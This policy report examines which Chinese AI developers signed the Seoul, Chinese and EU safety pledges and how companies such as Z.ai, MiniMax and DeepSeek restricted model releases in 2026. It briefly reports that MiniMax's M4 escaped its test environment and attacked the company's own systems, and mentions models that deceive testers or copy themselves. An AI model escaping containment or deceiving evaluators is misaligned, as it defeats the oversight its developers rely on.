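Chinese legal scholars have proposed limits on which models developers may publish. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers could publish basic models after filing paperwork, and frontier models after a security assessment and export review. They would have to keep technology central to national security closed, or open it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how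 to make biological or chemical weapons.

The government's own draft, published on 16 October 2026, was milder. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies but exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A new open-source release of a controlled technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which officials would issue almost as soon as a company applied, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces without an export licence.

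An automatic licence would leave a record of each release but give officials little chance to examine the model. Other parts of the draft are stricter. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. Whether these rules would cover a general-purpose model with those skills depends on the detailed definitions. The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). That rule protects Chinese secrets and applies regardless of how dangerous a model is to anyone else.

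Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to release models as open source and license them abroad. In late October, a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

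Companies might close their models for commercial reasons even if Beijing allows them to publish. ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba withheld the weights of its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model, probably to sell access through its large cloud business. It resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Start-ups have stronger reasons to stay open. They lack the chips to serve every customer themselves, and Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning a service that sends their data to a Chinese company.

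Webster expects Beijing to restrict releases only when the security risks clearly outweigh the benefits, perhaps after a major cyberattack or a laboratory demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen. Chinese experts told him that such dangers would probably appear first in the United States, because American models are several months ahead, and that Beijing would then have time to block a Chinese release. That plan works only if the American developer notices the danger and discloses it before a Chinese company publishes an equivalent model. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese scholars recognise that once weights are public, no regulator can recall them or see where they went.

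## Which Chinese companies have signed safety pledges?

Most leading Chinese AI developers have signed a safety pledge, but usually a domestic one. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese companies on the Seoul list. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu signed a Chinese pledge in December 2024 instead. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 came closer to the American leaders in 2026 than any other Chinese model, is on neither list.

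Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign the pledge in Seoul in May 2024. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four companies, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. In June 2026, the UK government's official page still listed 7 February 2025 as its last update.

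01.AI was giving up its largest training runs at about the time it signed, so MiniMax was the more important addition.

### A pledge to the regulator's own alliance

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, or Chinese AI Safety Commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) listed them by their legal names, which makes some hard to recognise in English. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu", and ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Under their familiar names, the first signatories were:

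- the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- the technology groups Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent
- the older AI and software companies 360, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- the state-owned operator China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of another, China Telecom

The alliance, known as AIIA, is an industry body that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Its secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the ministry. A company that signs an AIIA pledge is therefore making a promise to staff of one of its regulators.

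CAICT quickly followed up by asking the signatories to describe, by 15 March 2025, how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they organised their safety teams and which data they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks when encouraging companies to share how they evaluate risk. Chinese companies probably risk more by ignoring a ministry's think tank than by ignoring a British press release, although the pledge has no binding enforcement.

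AIIA pledges can also turn into law. Singer notes that AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and a joint industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that takes part early may get some say in the rules it later has to follow.

### How the Chinese text differs from Seoul's

The two pledges have so much in common, including some identical phrases, that Singer thinks the Seoul pledge directly inspired the Chinese one. But the Seoul pledge covers only frontier models, while the Chinese one covers the signatories' AI models in general. The broader coverage better suits an industry with many developers, because a company can't avoid the duties by staying slightly behind the frontier.

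Both groups promised red-teaming. The Seoul companies agreed to look for severe threats. The Chinese companies agreed to have specialists test models before each release or update, giving priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. These tests are useful but mostly concern reliability. A developer could thoroughly check whether its model gives sound medical advice without checking whether it helps someone make a pathogen.

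Both groups agreed to tell the public what their models can and cannot do. The Chinese companies also promised to describe potential risks in model documentation or service agreements. The Seoul signatories had to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, while the Chinese pledge set no publication deadline.

Only the Chinese pledge has a clause on open source, in which companies promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". This matters because Chinese developers publish so many of the strongest open models. But the pledge doesn't define "appropriate", so one company could delay a release for months of testing while another added a page of warnings, and both could say they had complied.

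The Chinese companies promised more on data security than the Seoul companies did. They agreed to encrypt customer data and to detect data poisoning, in which someone slips corrupted material into a model's training data. In a separate commitment on infrastructure, they promised regular penetration tests (staged break-ins to find weaknesses) and a plan for responding to real break-ins. The Seoul companies concentrated on protecting unreleased weights, which the Chinese pledge doesn't mention.

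The largest difference is that the Chinese pledge has no counterpart to the Seoul thresholds for severe risks, above which a company must abandon a model. The nearest equivalent is a promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines". The original Chinese is closer to "baselines that suit actual needs", which gives the company even more discretion.

A company that signed only the Chinese pledge has promised to have a process for identifying and reducing risks. The pledge does not prevent the company from releasing a model if that process fails.

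Singer suggests a political reason for leaving out such red lines. The Chinese government had cracked down on technology companies during the pandemic and wanted to show that it now welcomed AI. A list of models that companies must not build could have looked like another crackdown.

### Later Chinese pledges

Under CAICT's leadership, the China AI Safety and Development Association launched a revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. The revised text includes a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a call for companies to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. But it drops an earlier promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and it still has no threshold at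 which a company must stop.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) may make too much of DeepSeek's absence from this second round, which it describes as conspicuous. CAICT's announcement, republished by the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025), does not list any companies as signatories. In it, CAICT names research institutions that launched the text and says it will work with "signatory companies" to carry it out. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it refused to sign, and does not cancel its December 2024 signature.

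The pledges of 2026 were about AI agents. In early February, thirteen Chinese companies signed AIIA's commitments on agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which did not name them. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that the China Internet Association released a pact in July on how agents handle personal information. Its first 31 signatories included Tencent, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026).

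On 4 November, CAICT and a group of companies published a broader convention on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names 18 of the 20 organisations behind it, including Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary Douyin. DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are not among the 18.

Cui (2026), in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, reports that under the November convention companies are to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they work and build circuit breakers that cut off abnormal behaviour. They are also to share information about risks and deal with them jointly, to prevent agents from exceeding their permissions, leaking private data or getting out of control. These measures suit companies that run agents for customers, and most would not apply to a copy of a model running on someone else's computer.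 Much of the rest of the convention is about helping agents from different companies work together, which the signatories already have commercial reasons to want.

A government policy on agents had called for stronger industry self-discipline, and the November "self-discipline convention" was a way of carrying that out. It was therefore also less spontaneous than its title suggests.

### Why did so few Chinese companies sign in Seoul?

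Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they knew the pledge would be worth much less without the second most important country in frontier AI. He adds that the poor turnout did not necessarily mean a lack of interest, but he doesn't name the companies or say how they answered. The organisers may have overlooked DeepSeek, which few people had heard of in May 2024. By February 2025 it was well known in the field, but it still wasn't among the four new signatories.

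The promise to abandon dangerous models may have deterred some companies, although Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI accepted it. DeepSeek has since adopted a similar commitment on its own. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the company's policy of 3 December 2026, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model matches the frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek will publish the weights only when the remaining risk is far enough below its red lines. It will not release a model whose risk is unacceptable.

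DeepSeek's policy is narrower than the Seoul promise, which covers developing a dangerous model as well as releasing one. A new ethics committee, which the company will staff mainly from its own departments, must approve the riskier releases. Since DeepSeek has written red lines into its own policy, it can't object very strongly to them in principle, so something else about the Seoul list must explain why it hadn't joined by late 2026.

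Singer notes that the Chinese government often launches a domestic version of an idea before accepting the international one. In 2023, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. He hoped the December pledge would similarly prepare companies to sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. Ten days after his article appeared, MiniMax and 01.AI signed them, but the larger companies did not.

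The Paris summit gave Chinese companies little reason to sign a safety pledge. Concordia AI judged that the summit failed to produce concrete safety agreements like those of Bletchley and Seoul. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A Chinese company that signed the Seoul pledge after that would have been joining a British project when the British government seemed to be losing interest in it.

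The organisers, the British and South Korean governments, could also offer a Chinese company little beyond good publicity, and could do little to one that stayed away. The Chinese ministry can help or hinder every company on AIIA's list, and AI Frontiers judges that Chinese policy ranks frontier safety below development and economic growth. This probably best explains why the big companies didn't sign. The three that signed were all start-ups, which may have valued recognition abroad more than Alibaba or Tencent did, though this is a guess.

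### Europe's code

The European Union offers companies a stronger reason to sign. Its AI Act already imposes duties on developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) also expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. These are the "selective incentives" that Olson thought a large group needs.

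No Chinese company has signed the European Commission's AI code. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 first signatories, so the list had become slightly shorter.

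DeepSeek may see little to gain from signing the code's safety chapter, which matters only to developers of models with systemic risk. Its main models seem to fall below the AI Act's compute threshold for that category. Alibaba has probably passed the threshold, so it doesn't have the same reason for not signing. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are open to every developer of general-purpose models. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and prove their compliance in some other way.

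### Who has signed what?

The table shows the main developers and five of the pledges. The entries for China's 2024 commitments refer to the first 17 signatories. "Not named" means a company is not among the 18 organisations that 快科技 named.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, 2024 | Chinese agent convention, 2026 | EU code | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
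| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Not named | No | No |
| MiniMax | Yes, from 2025 | Yes | Not named | No | No |
| 01.AI | Yes, from 2025 | Yes | Not named | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Not named | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Baidu | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ByteDance | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tencent | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Xiaomi | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | Not named | No | No |
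| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The Seoul list and the first Chinese list together contain 34 companies, including eight of the ten developers that came within about ten points of the lead in 2026. The Seoul list alone includes six of the ten. The two missing from both lists are Xiaomi, which helped launch the agent convention, and Moonshot. Moonshot may have signed one of the other agent pledges, but those wouldn't commit it to testing a model like Kimi K3 for severe risks before publishing the weights.

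Of those ten developers, only Z.ai signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, also personally signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight leading developers. Z.ai was the only one whose chief executive had signed, and nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had.

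## Do signatories behave more safely than companies that stayed out?

On average, the Seoul signatories score better on safety than companies that didn't sign, but signing probably explains little of the difference. The highest-scoring companies had safety frameworks before they signed, and some signatories score lower than companies that never signed. In late 2026, Chinese signatories and non-signatories announced new limits on their strongest models within days of one another.

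### Who published the promised framework?

Each Seoul signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, a promise that is easy to check. Twelve of the 20 have published one.

| When the framework appeared | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the company signed | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Magic |
| After signing, by about the time of the summit | Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia |
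| Draft at the summit, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| No full framework found | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI |

The dates are the best evidence that the pledge changed what companies did. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published no framework for more than eight months after the pledge, then each published one in the week before the Paris summit or on its opening day. The pledge can't have prompted Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, which came out in 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the pledge was announced in Seoul, perhaps in anticipation of that summit.

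xAI was late. Its February draft applied only to future models that it was not yet developing, and it missed its own May deadline for a finished version.

None of the three Chinese signatories met the deadline. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that none had fulfilled the commitments, and described compliance among signatories elsewhere as patchy. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework from Z.ai and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

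A framework can also be too weak to constrain the company that wrote it. The institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model. If they are right, xAI could release a model that crossed one of its thresholds and not violate its framework.

### Nine companies graded

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades developers twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area and chose for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

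| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | F | F |
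| Mistral | Yes | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The seven signatories average 1.45 points, and the two companies that didn't sign average 0.67. But most of that gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks are older than the pledge. The other four signatories average 0.80, only slightly more than the non-signatories.

Nine companies are also too few to rule out chance. Alibaba ranks sixth and DeepSeek eighth, so their ranks add up to 14. If signing had nothing to do with the grades, two companies drawn at random would have a total of 14 or higher one time in six.

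Comparing companies from the same country removes some of the other differences between them. Z.ai signed in Seoul and Alibaba did not, yet their scores differ by only 0.01. The reviewers thought Z.ai was more transparent than its Chinese peers, while Alibaba disclosed more about whether its models tend to misbehave. They said the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies.

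Since the winter 2025 edition, grades have fallen for three of the six signatories that the institute graded both times (OpenAI, Z.ai and xAI), risen for one (Meta) and stayed the same for two (Anthropic and Google DeepMind). Of the two companies that hadn't signed, DeepSeek's grade fell and Alibaba's didn't change.

The index's design also favours signatories. Its indicators include whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, whether it signed the EU code and whether it answered the institute's own survey, so a company gains some credit just for signing. Other indicators, such as military use and protection for whistleblowers, have little to do with what companies promised in Seoul. The index omits MiniMax and Moonshot, and its evidence predates all three 2026 decisions described below.

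### How often do Chinese developers publish safety results?

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, made a much larger count, looking for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match a result to a specific model for 31 releases, and that only nine of those had a result by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some information that SemiAnalysis couldn't tie to one model.

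SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian summary of the research, adds that results for 16 models came out after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Such delays are serious for open-weight models, which people can copy on the first day. No results were published for 93% of reasoning models, the fastest-developing kind. Only three of the documents available at launch covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the one for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment.

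Neither account breaks the totals down by company, so they don't show whether signatories published more. Of the nine developers, only Z.ai and MiniMax signed in Seoul, but all except Moonshot and StepFun signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. That pledge has evidently not made it normal to publish test results, but the companies had promised to test their models and describe the risks, which they could do without publishing the results.

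The percentages also make disclosure look rarer than it would if SemiAnalysis had counted only important models. Suppose a company releases a model in four sizes, each in two versions, and each version in a full and a compressed format, which makes 16 releases. If the company publishes one safety report on the largest version, one release in 16, or about 6%, has a result, although the report may tell users most of what they need to know. The count also goes back to 2021, three years before either pledge existed, and includes no American developers for comparison.

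Some companies had their models tested but didn't publish the results. In July 2025 CAICT, the ministry think tank behind the Chinese pledge, released results for two DeepSeek models, nine of Alibaba's Qwen models and four of Zhipu's GLM models. It rated two of the 15 as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT hid the names of the models in most of its published results. With the names, readers could compare the four models from Zhipu, which had signed the Seoul commitments, with the 11 from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which hadn't.

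Chinese law leaves much of this to the companies. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. SecurityLab reports that a national safety framework of September 2026 discusses models that deceive their testers or escape from test environments but sets no binding thresholds.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

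In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

GLM-5.3's test results supported the concern. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn real flaws into attacks, only those two scored higher. Z.ai had deliberately developed this ability by having the model practise hacking tasks during training.

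The delay was the kind of caution the Seoul commitments were meant to encourage, but Z.ai didn't follow the method it had agreed to. It hadn't published a danger threshold, and it announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what test results would have made it wait two months or keep the weights private permanently.

The length of the delay doesn't distinguish Z.ai from companies that stayed out either. Moonshot, which signed neither pledge, had waited 11 days before publishing Kimi K3's weights. Z.ai planned to wait three days longer, although unlike Moonshot it also restricted access during that time and gave a safety reason.

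Z.ai presented the release as a way to help defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also admitted that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

### DeepSeek writes a policy without signing

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but on 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of a policy that contains much of what the signatories had promised. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes its four risk areas:

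- **Cyberattacks:** a model makes attacks on computer systems easier.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** a model helps someone design or develop a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion or deception.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, for example because it copies or improves itself.

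In each area, DeepSeek will test what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to explain the difference between ability and tendency. A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is less dangerous than one that does.

DeepSeek then compares the model with its competitors and assigns it to one of three tiers.

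| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of the model against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards, consideration of a staged release and approval from the ethics committee |
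| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and an analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek assigns a separate tier to each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with average scores overall could therefore be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking, and the L3 rating alone would block the release of its weights unless DeepSeek could show a safety margin. DeepSeek will approve the hosted service and the weights separately, so it can sell access to a model whose weights it considers too risky to publish.

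The testing rules suit open models better than most of the Seoul text does. If DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it will test that model without the filters that run on its servers. For L2 models, it will also prioritize safeguards that keep working after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data might qualify, but monitoring customers would not.

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

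The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams testing a model must be independent of those releasing it. That protects the tests, but some of the people who decide how to act on the results work in departments that benefit from a release.

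Much depends on the committee's judgement, because DeepSeek relies on experts, sets no numerical limits and doesn't specify how large a safety margin must be. ChinaTechNews notes that the company hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the margin for its most capable models. DeepSeek will also decide which competing models to use for comparison.

The policy's safeguards for open weights also include licence terms that cover the four kinds of harm. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's plan to keep using its usual MIT licence, which is permissive and contains no such terms.

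The strictest tier probably restricts DeepSeek little for now, since its latest models were outside the world's top 20 in December. Most of its next releases will probably fall into L1 or L2. The policy will be a better test of DeepSeek's intentions when the company has a model that leads in one of the four areas and could attract a lot of attention by publishing it.

Outsiders will be able to check much sooner whether DeepSeek publishes a model card with every general-purpose model, as it agreed to do. Each card should list the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarize the results and give its reasons for release. If DeepSeek does this, every new model should have the kind of launch-day result that SemiAnalysis found for nine of 857 releases.

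### MiniMax restricts M4

MiniMax, a Seoul signatory since February 2025, launched its M4 model the same day DeepSeek published its policy. MiniMax said M4 was at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks it had observed. It weakened some of M4's cybersecurity abilities in the public version and kept the weights private for the time being.

MiniMax's reasons were unusually specific. Ma (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that, during training and testing, MiniMax saw M4 break modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks. The model also found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It combined flaws to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, and the company then improved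 its security.

AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) reports that the encryption algorithms a MiniMax model broke had been submitted to NIST, the American standards agency. NIST rejects many of the algorithms it receives, so these may not protect anything in use. Accounts differ on which model broke them. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes the break to a separate model called MIM, which MiniMax shares only with vetted researchers.

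According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, MiniMax plans to publish the weights once its own staff and outside evaluators have checked the model's safety. It hopes this will take only a few weeks. The outside evaluation goes further than the Seoul commitments require. But MiniMax was already selling access to the public version, so those tests will come after the launch, though before the weights are published.

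### What else could explain these choices?

**Stronger models** are probably the main reason. A company has no reason to restrict hacking skills that its model doesn't have, and Chinese models became much better at hacking in 2026. MiniMax's own systems were among M4's targets, so it would have had a reason to act even without signing anything. Ma also reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, none of them Seoul signatories, have announced new restrictions to prevent misuse. If signatories and non-signatories respond to the same danger at about the same time, the danger explains their actions better than signing does.

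Regulators had also been becoming more involved. The Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with Z.ai only weeks before GLM-5.3 came out, and its draft export controls of October covered AI hacking tools. MiniMax will give M4's restricted abilities only to approved domestic research institutions. A condition based on nationality fits export policy better than it fits the Seoul commitments, under which a model's danger doesn't depend on where its users are.

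Z.ai may also have been under pressure from Washington. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and a visible delay might have made Z.ai look more responsible to American officials.

Liability is harder to assess because none of the three companies gave it as a reason. Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their shareholders could sue if a model caused a disaster that the company had foreseen and hidden. DeepSeek has no public shareholders but adopted the most detailed policy of the three, which suggests that a company doesn't need this kind of liability to adopt one.

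Reputation matters to a company that wants foreign customers. In late October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported weaknesses that a Chinese safety group had found in DeepSeek's latest model. DeepSeek published its policy five weeks later, and may also have been following its competitors. 刘 notes that in November OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model until January. Safety warnings can also be good advertising, since calling a model too dangerous to publish suggests to customers that the model is very capable.

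MiniMax and Z.ai both gave something up when they restricted their models, so the restrictions are better evidence of caution than a written policy alone. MiniMax weakened the version of M4 it sells, which makes the product less useful to some paying customers. Z.ai gave up two weeks of the publicity and wider use that open weights bring. Commercial interest could explain a delay in publishing weights, since no other company can host M4 and undercut MiniMax's price while the weights are private, but it can't explain why MiniMax weakened its own product.

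The pledges could still have helped, because a company that has signed one may already have a safety team and know how to test for dangerous abilities when they appear. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax is reported to have mentioned the Seoul commitments when discussing these decisions, but companies often follow a practice without saying where it came from.

### What would a fair test need?

A fair test would compare how companies changed after signing with how similar companies changed over the same period. MiniMax and Moonshot would make a good pair because both are Chinese start-ups that publish open weights, but MiniMax signed in Seoul in February 2025 and Moonshot never did. Suppose MiniMax published safety results for 2% of its models before that date and 12% afterwards, while Moonshot went from 2% to 9%. The pledge could then account for at most about three of MiniMax's ten percentage points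 of improvement, since Moonshot improved by seven without signing. SemiAnalysis must have the real figures for both companies, since it checked their releases one by one.

One pair wouldn't be enough, because MiniMax's stock market listing in Hong Kong might also have made it more open. Researchers would need many pairs of companies matched by country, release method and model strength. Model strength is especially important because a company with a weak model can safely publish it without much testing, but would look careless beside a signatory with a dangerous one.

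Researchers would also need to look beyond paperwork. They could run the same tests on every company's models at launch, without knowing who had signed, and record whether the company delayed or restricted the models that did worst. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's programme because American law made plants report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined. AI has no equivalent source of data. Governments test some models and CAICT tests others, but neither covers every developer, and CAICT does not publish most of the names.

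Even a careful comparison could miss part of a pledge's effect if companies that stayed out copied those that signed. DeepSeek may have picked up Seoul-style thresholds indirectly, through Chinese researchers. AI Frontiers reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework in July 2025 that built on international practice, and that the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 refers to the red lines in the second version of that framework. If the thresholds did spread this way, DeepSeek's improvement would make signing look ineffective in a simple comparison, even though the pledge had helped to cause it.

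## Do companies relax their promises when rivals catch up?

Several leading companies have made their safety promises depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic has withdrawn a major promise partly because of competition. But there is little evidence so far that any company has removed a safeguard already in use because a rival had weaker safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had held back training for safety reasons, despite strong competition.

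A conditional clause lets a company change its safeguards in response to what other developers do or release. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help build a biological weapon unless it can block requests for that help. If a competitor then publishes an equally capable model with no protection, the promise still holds unless a conditional clause lets the company reconsider it.

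### What the clauses allow

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. In its announcement of the change, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
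- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework containing it as the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

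Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model reaches the most serious danger thresholds only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If an attacker could already get the same help from another company's model, Meta could argue that its own model was not unique. OpenAI has to announce when it lowers its requirements, but Meta could reach a similar result without an announcement, because its model would never have crossed the threshold.

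### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, contained the best-known promise to stop. As quoted by PC Gamer, it required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the framework as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

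That commitment was always somewhat conditional. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

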